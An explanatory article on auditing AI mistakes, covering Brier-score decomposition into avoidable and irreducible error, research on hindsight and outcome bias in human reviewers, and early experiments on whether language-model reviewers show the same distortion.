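# Separating foreseeable failures from hindsight bias in audits of AI mistakes

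## What makes an AI's mistake foreseeable and not just bad luck?

In an audit of an AI mistake, a reviewer examines whether the system could have done better with what it had at the time. Developers use these audits to decide what to fix, and a hospital or regulator may use them to decide whether to keep trusting the system. Unlike the system, the reviewer usually knows how the case ended.

Whether a failed forecast was a mistake or bad luck depends on how much doubt the evidence available at the time justified. For example, a model might give a 90% chance in early March that a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of the month, and the month ends without a vote. A reviewer then finds an article, published two days before the forecast, in which two members of the governing coalition complain about the bill. Coalition members complain about plenty of bills that pass, and even a good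 forecaster's 90% forecasts fail about one time in ten, so the article and the missed vote don't by themselves show that the forecast was careless. The reviewer has to judge how much doubt the article justified together with everything else on record in early March.

### Before and after the outcome

An *ex ante* judgment of the forecast uses only what was available before the outcome, while an *ex post* judgment is made with the outcome known. The true answer becomes known at the question's *resolution*, here the end of 31 March. The *information set* is everything the system had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, when it acted. If the model could search the news, the article belongs to the set even though the model never opened it. Although a report from 20 March appeared before resolution, it does not belong to the set because the model had already given its forecast.

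An auditor has to specify the information set before asking what the system should have concluded. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) treats every limit on forecasting as relative to a "declared" information set, so the best achievable performance depends on which set is declared. A theorem in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows that enlarging the set never worsens the expected score of the ideal forecast, and improves it unless the smaller set already led to the same forecast. So a reviewer who adds sources after the fact, such as a paywalled newsletter or a phone call to a party official, can only raise the standard that the system has to meet, and adding enough of them can make almost any failure look like an oversight.

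Forecasters have standard measures of how good their probabilities are. Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often events happen, so that events given 90% happen nine times in ten. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast about the bill scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 because the bill did not pass. It would have scored 0.01 if the bill had passed. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

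### An avoidable part and an irreducible part

Let q be the best probability that the information set supports, and p the probability that the model gave. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With chance 1 − q it does not happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the avoidable part. It is zero when the model gives the probability that the information supports, and it grows with the square of the distance between the two probabilities. The term q(1 − q) measures the *irreducible uncertainty* about a bad outcome, which remains even with the best use of the information set. It peaks at 0.25 when q is one half.

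*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as forecasters, gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Alice's expected squared error is 0.24, all of it irreducible. Bob's is 0.40, of which 0.16 was avoidable. A count of hits and misses would rank them equally, because both would bet on the same outcome.

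For the 90% forecast about the bill, consider two possible values of q:

| | q = 0.85 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable part, (p − q)² | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Irreducible part, q(1 − q) | 0.1275 | 0.24 |
| Expected score | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Chance that the bill fails | 15% | 60% |
| Score if the bill fails | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Score if the bill passes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The model was slightly overconfident if q = 0.85 but badly wrong if q = 0.4, where the avoidable part is a hundred times as large. We can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, because it is 0.81 in both if the bill fails and 0.01 in both if it passes. Even with q = 0.4, the bill passes four times in ten, and the poor forecast then gets a nearly perfect score.

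The failure is some evidence about q, since it is four times as likely if q = 0.4 as if q = 0.85. A reviewer who initially thought the two values equally likely should now put 80% on q = 0.4. But if the reviewer has reason to think that q = 0.4 for only one in twenty of the model's 90% forecasts, the same failure raises the probability that q = 0.4 from 5% to about 17%, and bad luck remains the better explanation.

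*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the same kind of split for every proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians often call the distance from the true probability "epistemic" and the remainder "aleatoric", as *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) does. "Aleatoric" can mislead because it suggests a fixed amount of randomness in the world. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that this irreducible part depends on what the forecaster can observe, and that richer data can shrink it. Someone who could read the coalition's private messages might have put the bill's chances at 5% and been unsurprised when it failed, but the failure may still have been bad luck for a model with access only to public news.

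A good calibration record does not rule out avoidable error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two equally common kinds of case, one where an event has a 90% chance and one where it has a 10% chance. A forecaster who ignores the difference and always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet 0.16 of the expected Brier score of 0.25 was avoidable. Similarly, if three quarters of a model's 90% forecasts concern near-certain events and the rest concern events with a 60% chance, about nine in ten come true, so the forecasts are calibrated. But nearly all the failures come from the 60% group, where the available information supported a lower forecast.

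What such a forecaster lacks is *discrimination*, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that really differ. *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes the expected score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where "uncertainty" is the score that a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency. (Many statisticians call discrimination "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

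### Why nobody observes q

The arithmetic would settle most disputes if an auditor knew q, but the auditor has only one outcome and can't rerun March to get more. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same problem for predictions such as five-year survival after a cancer diagnosis. One can read such a probability as a frequency, meaning the share of patients of a given type who survive. That works while the description of a patient is coarse. Once it includes the patient's whole genome, each patient is the only one of that type, and there is no frequency to count. Dwork and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell from outcomes alone whether chance played any part or every case was determined in advance.

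An average score over many forecasts does not show how much of the error was avoidable. Yang and colleagues scored language models on 1,367 events from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market prices. The same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly certain an hour ahead, so Yang and colleagues warn against reading raw Brier scores without a baseline and use the market price as a rough gauge of how predictable each event was. An auditor of a single failure likewise needs indirect evidence about q, such as what a comparable agent concluded from the same information, or doubts that somebody wrote down before the outcome was known.

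The easiest estimate of q to get is the reviewer's own opinion, but knowing the outcome can distort it. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result rather than by how good it was given the information available at the time. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the difference with a risky operation in which the patient dies. Under hindsight bias, people exaggerate how foreseeable the death was. Under outcome bias, they think worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, regardless of how foreseeable they believe the death was.

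In the formula, hindsight bias moves the reviewer's estimate of q towards what happened, and squaring magnifies the shift. Suppose the information supported q = 0.85 and the reviewer, knowing that the bill failed, puts it at 0.6. The apparent avoidable part rises 36-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.09. Outcome bias can occur even without a mistake about q, since a reviewer can accept that 0.85 was right and still mark the forecast down because the bill failed.

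It is sometimes reasonable to consider the outcome when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish information that only the decision maker had from information that the judge has too. A bad outcome is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision if the judge lacks some of the decision maker's information, but it adds nothing once the judge has all of it, including the probabilities. This makes logs important when auditing an AI system. If nobody recorded which pages the model retrieved, a failure is some evidence of a poor search, whereas a full record lets the reviewer examine the search itself.

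### Predictable, avoidable, blameworthy

Saying that an AI "should have seen this coming" can mean that the outcome was predictable, that the error was avoidable with reasonable effort, or that someone is to blame. Auditors often move from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own evidence.

Predictability depends only on how likely the bad outcome was, given the information set. An *avoidable error* is one that a better use of the information set would have made less likely or less harmful on average, so the auditor also has to name an alternative and account for its drawbacks. If a user asks an agent to attempt a repair that works one time in five, and there is no better option, failure is predictable but unavoidable, and the attempt may still be right. Failure from a rare but disastrous fault is unlikely, but it is avoidable if a check that takes almost no effort would have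 caught the fault.

Blame further requires a person or an organisation that had a duty and fell short of a standard. If a model misses an article because its operator switched off web search to save money, the question of blame concerns the operator. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish more severely when the damage is greater, partly because the damage is a clue to negligence when nobody can find out what the person knew. A reviewer who has to say who was "responsible" may therefore give weight to the harm that actually followed, but should leave it out when judging how good the decision was.

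### A wrong diagnosis and a failed agent run

Most AI systems do more than state probabilities, and the expected loss from their actions can be split the same way. The avoidable part is the expected loss of the chosen action minus that of the best action available given the same information. The expected loss of that best action is irreducible.

*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a case that divided opinion. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction and wrote that down, but they agreed that she would try a constipation medicine first and return if it did not work. This spared her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. She came back the next day with an obstruction from an umbilical hernia and needed surgery. Most of a panel of experts said this was a diagnostic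 error, specifically a delayed diagnosis, if her symptoms on the first day had made the hernia likely. If it had been very unlikely, waiting might have been good practice. The panel knew the final diagnosis but had no estimate of how likely the hernia had been on the first day.

Definitions of diagnostic error differ on whether to use information that emerged after the diagnosis. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of these definitions. An early one is based on the more definitive information that eventually emerged. A more recent one, from a US government health agency, covers missed opportunities "based on the information that existed at the time".

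Judging an AI's decision only by the information available at the time does not guarantee agreement about whether it was a mistake. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health adviser for consumers, on 60 written scenarios for which three physicians had set the correct urgency. In one asthma scenario, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the system named early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting, which looks like a failure to use information it already had. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six other models also rated the benchmark's symptom-only asthma case below an emergency. It questions whether "emergency" is the only defensible label for a patient who can speak in full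 sentences after four inhaler doses, and the clinician who audited the case thought other labels were defensible. The patient was fictional and had no outcome, so hindsight cannot explain why clinicians with the same facts disagreed about how urgent the case was.

Suppose a coding agent is upgrading a software library in a company's billing program. It runs a quick set of tests, which pass, and installs the new version. That night the program charges 300 customers twice. If the library's release notes warned of the change that caused this, the agent could have avoided the error with a few seconds' reading. If the cause was a bug that nobody discovered until a week later, and no test available to the agent would have exposed it, the agent had bad luck.

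The harder case lies between them. Suppose a full set of tests costs $20 to run and would have caught the fault, and a billing failure costs $2,000. If the chance of a failure, given the information set, was 5%, skipping the tests carried an expected loss of $100, so running them would have avoided a net $80. If the chance was 0.5%, the expected loss was $10, and skipping the tests was the better decision. Once a failure happens, customers will complain just as much in either case, and the $20 saved will seem trivial.

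### Where the split fits badly

Luck plays almost no part in some mistakes. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24, answers 418, and gives 90% confidence that this is right. The question fully determines the correct answer, 408, so q, the probability that the model's answer is right, is 0. The irreducible part of the score is therefore 0, and the whole score of 0.81 was avoidable. In practice, an ambiguous question or an error in the answer key may move q slightly away from 0 or 1, but almost all of the error in such slips is avoidable, and asking whether anyone could have foreseen it adds little.

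Longer calculations are harder to judge, because the available information can determine an answer that nobody has time to work out. Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every outcome is already determined, but no efficient procedure can predict which of two ways each case will go. The best feasible forecast with limited computing power is then 50%, although a forecaster with unlimited power could give 0 or 1 each time. Similarly, a program's code may determine whether it will crash, but an agent with an hour to search a million lines may be unable to find the fault. The auditor then has to ask how much searching the risk of a crash would have justified.

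## How far does knowing the outcome distort human reviewers?

Reviewers have to estimate q, the probability supported by the information set, because they can't observe it, and they usually already know how the case ended. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes such estimates, first in students reading about obscure wars and later in doctors, safety experts and mock jurors.

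### The founding experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true. Each group was given a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. The uninformed students gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than the uninformed students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

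Two further experiments come closer to an audit. Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 percentage points more likely than uninformed students did. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither instruction reduced the effect by a statistically significant amount. If a reviewer of the 90% forecast about the parliamentary bill shifted by 9.2 points, the bill's failure would seem 24% likely when the evidence supported 15%. The part of the expected score that seemed avoidable would rise about eightfold, from 0.0025 to 0.02.

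Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each statement in the account on a seven-point scale. One statement was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1, and the uninformed group rated it 4.3. Students told to ignore the ending thought they would have seen the same relevance without knowing it. Similarly, the article about the coalition's complaints looks important to an auditor partly because the bill failed.

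Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval isn't centred on 0.12, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. The second failure, by Pinto (2024), may come from the same project, because its summary is almost identical to a sentence in the Brazilian study's abstract. There are more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, and many found it in other settings, so there is little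 doubt that the bias exists. But its size varies too much for an auditor to correct for it by subtracting a fixed ten points from every reviewer's estimate.

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by telling participants the probabilities, so they had no need to infer them from the result. In one case, a man with heart disease could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

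In a later experiment, 111 students imagined a partner who chose between two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In two of the conditions, the partner drew from the unknown deck, won or lost, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a loss, since a black card suggests a bad deck, but made less sense after a win. The students therefore had a sound reason to prefer the partner who lost, but on the whole they favored the one who won. Of the 29 students whose partner won, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

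Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it should count, although the 8% figure was the same in both versions. An organisation that asks reviewers to judge a decision by its quality can't assume they agree that the outcome should not count.

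### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three levels. People may misremember what they predicted (memory distortion), believe that events could not have gone otherwise (inevitability), or feel they personally foresaw the result (foreseeability). Roese and Vohs say the evidence for separating the levels is still sparse, but each would harm an audit differently.

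Memory distortion means remembering one's earlier judgment as closer to the outcome than it was. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered the probabilities they had given as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. In an audit, this mostly affects witnesses. An engineer may sincerely remember warning that the model was overconfident about parliamentary votes, when the actual warning was a passing remark about politics in general. The original message, if anyone kept it, is better evidence than the engineer's memory.

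A good explanation makes an outcome seem inevitable. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when the story is more coherent, and that people tend to stop at the first cause that comes to mind. A reviewer who has found the article about the coalition has a coherent story, and may stop looking even if the bill actually missed its deadline because the speaker fell ill. The developers may then spend a month improving a search tool that had nothing to do with the failure.

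In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had groups of doctors discuss the risks in a psychiatric case and told them halfway through that it had ended in suicide, in homicide or without incident. In preliminary results from ten participants, the ending did not change which treatment plans the doctors favoured. But those who heard about a homicide began to stress passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before. So a reviewer whose verdict stays the same after learning the outcome can still give a misleading account of which evidence stood out beforehand.

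Foreseeability concerns what reviewers believe they could have predicted. Those who feel they would have seen the failure coming will hold the system to that imagined standard. Self-esteem can strengthen or weaken this feeling. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who controlled a situation tend to say nobody could have foreseen its failure, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew. If that carries over to AI, the team that built a failed system will tend to understate how foreseeable the failure was and an outside critic will tend to overstate it, so we may learn little about the evidence from their disagreement.

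### Doctors judging other doctors

Knowing the outcome also affects the judgments of professional reviewers, who know far more about their cases than students know about the Gurkhas. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies. Caplan and colleagues (1991) found that anaesthetists reviewing care more often called it inadequate when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked physicians to look for faulty reasoning, such as cognitive biases, in the handling of ambiguous cases. The physicians identified twice as many errors when the diagnosis turned out wrong, although the reasoning was identical.

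In an experiment at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, van Sassen and colleagues gave 62 supervisors six fictional cases handled by trainees in general practice. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered on antibiotics in one version, but had a clot and got worse in the other. Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly. The supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good endings and 5.25 after bad ones. The lowest pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade was a pass when the case ended well and a fail when it ended badly.

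The supervisors also wrote comments, and about 97% of their points concerned the trainee's reasoning and actions. They made more negative points after a bad outcome but hardly ever mentioned the outcome itself. A manager who read only the comments would have seen careful criticism of the trainee's method, with little sign that luck had affected the mark. The same could happen in a written audit of an AI system that discusses only the system's reasoning.

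The trainee overlooked the second diagnosis in both versions, so the gap alone can't show whether the supervisors were too harsh after bad endings or too lenient after good ones. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included a group that learned no ending in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians, and randomly varied whether each case came with a good ending, a bad one or none. The doctors judged whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

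| | Good ending | No ending given | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain: care judged adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Abdominal pain: estimated chance of a bad outcome | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Trauma: care judged adequate | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Trauma: estimated chance of a bad outcome | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain: care judged adequate | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| Chest pain: estimated chance of a bad outcome | 38% | 49% | 62% |

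In the abdominal case, which the researchers had chosen as an example of good care, almost all the distortion came from the bad ending. It cut the share of doctors who found the care adequate from 84% to 44%, while a good ending hardly changed it. In the chest-pain case, which involved poor care, the good ending had the larger effect. It tripled the share who found the care adequate, from 8% to 24%, so a lucky outcome can also hide a real fault. In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the ending made no significant difference to either judgment. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias is weaker when the care is excellent, and note that the bad outcome in this case was rare and that all the groups recognised this. By the same reasoning, an audit should be least prone to this bias when the system's conduct was plainly excellent, but few disputed failures involve such conduct.

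### When responsibility rises and avoidability does not

These results suggest that a bad outcome looks more foreseeable in hindsight, which makes the error look more avoidable and leads the reviewer to blame somebody for it. A study of patient-safety incidents doesn't fit this pattern. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. They varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm, or death. Although the title refers to investigators, only 41 participants had expertise in patient safety, while 71 were healthcare staff and 100 were members of the public.

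On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility for the incident rose from 2.99 with little or no harm to 3.16 with severe harm and 3.25 with death, but the ratings of how avoidable the incident was barely changed (4.02, 3.98 and 3.98). Participants also chose more punitive recommendations after a death (67) than after little or no harm (42).

Hindsight may still affect judgments of avoidability. Even the harmless versions described an incident, so no participant rated the same conduct without knowing that something had gone wrong. That knowledge may have raised all three avoidability ratings equally. The investigation's findings also listed contributing factors, which probably made prevention look easy, and ratings near 4 out of 5 left little room to rise. In the emergency cases, by contrast, Plaum and colleagues compared a bad ending with no ending, and knowing the bad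 ending raised the estimated chance of a bad outcome.

Both studies are consistent with the idea that knowing a failure happened affects how foreseeable it seems, while the severity of the harm mainly affects blame. The anaesthetists' responses complicate this, because the severity of the injury changed their view of the care itself. Either way, auditors should ask about avoidability and responsibility separately. If the only question on the form is "how serious was the mistake?", reviewers will rate a fatal error and a harmless one differently even when they think both were equally avoidable.

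Expertise in patient safety seemed to help somewhat in Lea and colleagues' study. Experts held staff less responsible overall, and the outcome affected their judgments less. Even so, 10 of the 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with 6 after little or no harm.

### Mock juries and warnings

Jurors in a negligence trial already know about the harm when they judge what the defendant could reasonably have known. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, compared people who considered a danger in advance with people who judged it in a mock trial. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes the materials, a slide show about ice endangering a bridge. One group considered the danger before the accident had happened. A second group heard the same expert testimony in a trial held after the ice had caused damage. A third group saw the trial and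 then heard the judge caution them about judging how likely an event was once they knew it had happened.

People who knew about the damage found it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent, and the judge's warning did not eliminate this effect. The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine about trials, reports the same for jury instructions and single warnings in general. In most studies of negligence, people who knew about the harm were more likely to find negligence. However, Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that the result is clear-cut only for students and people eligible for jury service, so mock juries are a weaker guide to how trained judges or full-time auditors behave.

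The failure of warnings fits the earlier experiments. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcome when he told them to, and some of Baron and Hershey's students let it influence them while denying that it had. In *Complexity in simulation-based education*, Motavalli and Nestel (2016) reviewed the research for people who train doctors with simulated emergencies and concluded that nobody has shown that knowing about hindsight bias reduces it. A paragraph about the bias at the top of an audit form will therefore probably do little to reduce it.

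### Other outcomes, checklists and experience

Asking reviewers to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1988) in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Physicians who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, but they still showed some.

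The number of reasons matters. In experiments that asked for either two or ten explanations of an outcome that did not happen, asking for two reduced hindsight bias, but ten were hard to think of, and that difficulty made the alternative seem implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three. For the bill, a reviewer might write that coalition members often complain before voting in favour, and that the government could have won over the critics with a small amendment.

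Some thoughts about what might have been make hindsight bias worse. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" gives a neat cause for the defeat, which Roese and Vohs report makes it seem more inevitable. "If the model had opened the article, it would have given the bill 60%" has the same form. An auditor can't avoid such sentences, because calling an error avoidable means saying what the system should have done. It would help to also say how the bill might have passed despite the complaints, and whether a model that opened every such article would have lowered its forecasts for many bills that passed.

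A checklist's usefulness depends on its questions. Zwaan and colleagues' physicians were searching for errors when they found twice as many after a wrong diagnosis, so a list of possible errors may only give reviewers more ways to express hindsight bias. A form that covers both strengths and weaknesses may not help either. The supervisors in Rotterdam wrote down both and then marked each trainee again, and the second marks were no different from the first. There is better evidence for requiring reviewers to list two plausible alternative outcomes than for adding another heading for mistakes.

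It is unclear whether experience reduces hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). The first, from 1991, linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but the second, from 2004, used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation. Among the doctors Plaum and colleagues studied, years of clinical experience made no difference.

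Motavalli and Nestel report that video replays can increase hindsight bias because they show events leading smoothly to their ending. Reading an AI agent's log from the first step to the final crash may have the same effect, although the video studies did not test logs. Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing a simulation to discuss it before the ending is known.

### When an outcome is real evidence

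Critics of this research can object that it is often sensible to learn from an outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Somebody draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The fifth ball drawn is blue. The best estimate of the proportion of blue balls was 50% before that draw, and it should be higher afterwards. A plain count gives three out of five, or 60%.

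The higher figure is right for the sixth draw, but it does not show that a forecaster who said 50% before the fifth draw made a mistake, because the two red and two blue balls already drawn supported 50%. Roese and Vohs make the same distinction, noting that hindsight is useful for present and future decisions but can mislead when people use it to judge what somebody should have known in the past. So a developer can reasonably lower the model's forecasts for the next bill because of this failure and still conclude that the last forecast was sound.

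Learning and hindsight bias can happen together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes research by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which people estimated the values of some objects and then learned the true values. Afterward, they made better estimates for new objects, but they also remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They had lost track of how little they knew before, and an auditor needs to establish what was known at that earlier point.

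An outcome can also be fair evidence about the past decision when the judge lacks some of the decision maker's information, as Baron and Hershey accept, or has the whole record but doesn't know how to interpret it. For example, a reviewer who is unsure how much doubt the coalition article justified may take the bill's failure as a sign that the article justified more.

This defence doesn't cover all the experiments. In Baron and Hershey's bypass case, everyone knew that the risk was 8%, so the patient's death gave them no new information about it. Knowing the outcome also couldn't help Fischhoff's students work out what they or others would have said without it. The case of the emergency doctors is harder to judge, because they had to estimate the risk themselves, and a bad outcome could have justified slightly higher estimates.

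Doctors who saw no ending put the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal case at 15%, while those who read about a bad ending said 32%. A rough calculation suggests that one bad ending justifies a smaller increase. If an estimate m rests on n comparable cases, one more case that ends badly moves it to (mn + 1)/(n + 1). With 20 comparable patients, 15% would rise to about 19%. A rise to 32% would be about right if the doctors had only four comparable patients to go on. Two thirds of the doctors in the study had at least ten years of clinical experience, and even if few of their patients had closely resembled this one, four is a very low number for a complaint as common as abdominal pain.

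Rational updating also has to work in both directions. In the earlier example, where one in twenty of the model's 90% forecasts deserved only 40%, the bill's failure raised the suspicion of a bad forecast from 5% to about 17%. If the bill had passed, the suspicion should have fallen to about 2%. These two figures average to the original 5% when weighted by how likely each result was before the vote. The doctors' estimates for chest pain pass this test, since 62% after a bad ending and 38% after a good one average to about 50%, close to the 49% given by doctors who saw no ending. The estimates for abdominal pain fail it, because even a good ending went with a higher estimate of the danger, 20% against 15%, though a gap that small may be chance. A reviewer who sees only failures never makes the downward adjustments, so their suspicion of the system can only grow.

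## Do AI models that review mistakes show the same distortion?

Language models now do much of this reviewing. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, explain that AI agents produce too many runs for people to grade by hand, and that the records are often too long and technical. Developers therefore give the record to another model, often with tools to run code or query the database that the agent worked on. The reviewing model usually also gets hints, such as the correct answer, a failed test or a note from an earlier check. The question itself can reveal the outcome, as when a developer asks why a forecast went wrong.

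Hindsight bias is easier to measure in models than in people. A model can judge the same case in two separate sessions, once with the outcome and once without, and it has no memory of the first judgment when it makes the second.

### The first experiments

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated a study of legal responsibility with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. Each model first estimated how likely someone's conduct was to cause harm. It was then told whether the harm had happened and, with its estimate still in view, answered six questions about probability, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. People's ratings differed by at most 0.83 standard deviations between the bad and neutral outcomes. The ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 differed on all six questions, by 1.43 to 5.97 standard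 deviations. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers, and only its two probability ratings clearly differed.

Measuring in standard deviations makes the models' distortion look larger than it was. Their answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same gap in ratings equals nearly twice as many standard deviations. This would turn an effect of 0.83 into about 1.5, which could explain the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest.

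Almeida and colleagues also showed each model both endings together. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence then no longer differed significantly between endings, although it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. Claude 2.1's negligence ratings still differed widely, and most of Llama 2's gaps grew. GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 of its usable runs, but a model that always answers 50% can't show hindsight bias in its estimates, however poor they are.

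Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. All 20 are now several generations old.

### Telling a model to set the outcome aside

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and published the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. One situation might be a man leaving a carton of milk out overnight, with sour milk as one of the consequences.

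In the foresight condition, the model read the situation and estimated how likely a consequence was. In a second condition, it also learned that the consequence had happened, and Jhang asked it to set this aside and reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone". In a third, Jhang asked for the same reconstruction without telling the model to set the outcome aside. The table shows how far the average answer moved from the foresight estimate, in percentage points. A positive number is a shift towards the disclosed outcome, as in hindsight bias. The last column is the sum of two differences that Jhang reports separately.

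| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), low reasoning | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, small open-weight) | −7.8 | +46.4 |

The first four configurations shifted slightly away from the outcome, although Jhang had predicted a shift towards it even with the instruction. Each shift was smaller than five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest. Fischhoff's students, who received a similar instruction, still rated the reported ending 9.2 points too high.

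Without the instruction, three of the models' answers moved by almost half the scale. These models may have been answering a different question from the one asked. When Jhang disclosed a consequence and asked how likely it was, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time, which is reasonable for something that has happened. It may often have read the request for a reconstruction as the same question. That would be a misunderstanding rather than hindsight bias as psychologists define it, but it would distort an audit in the same way.

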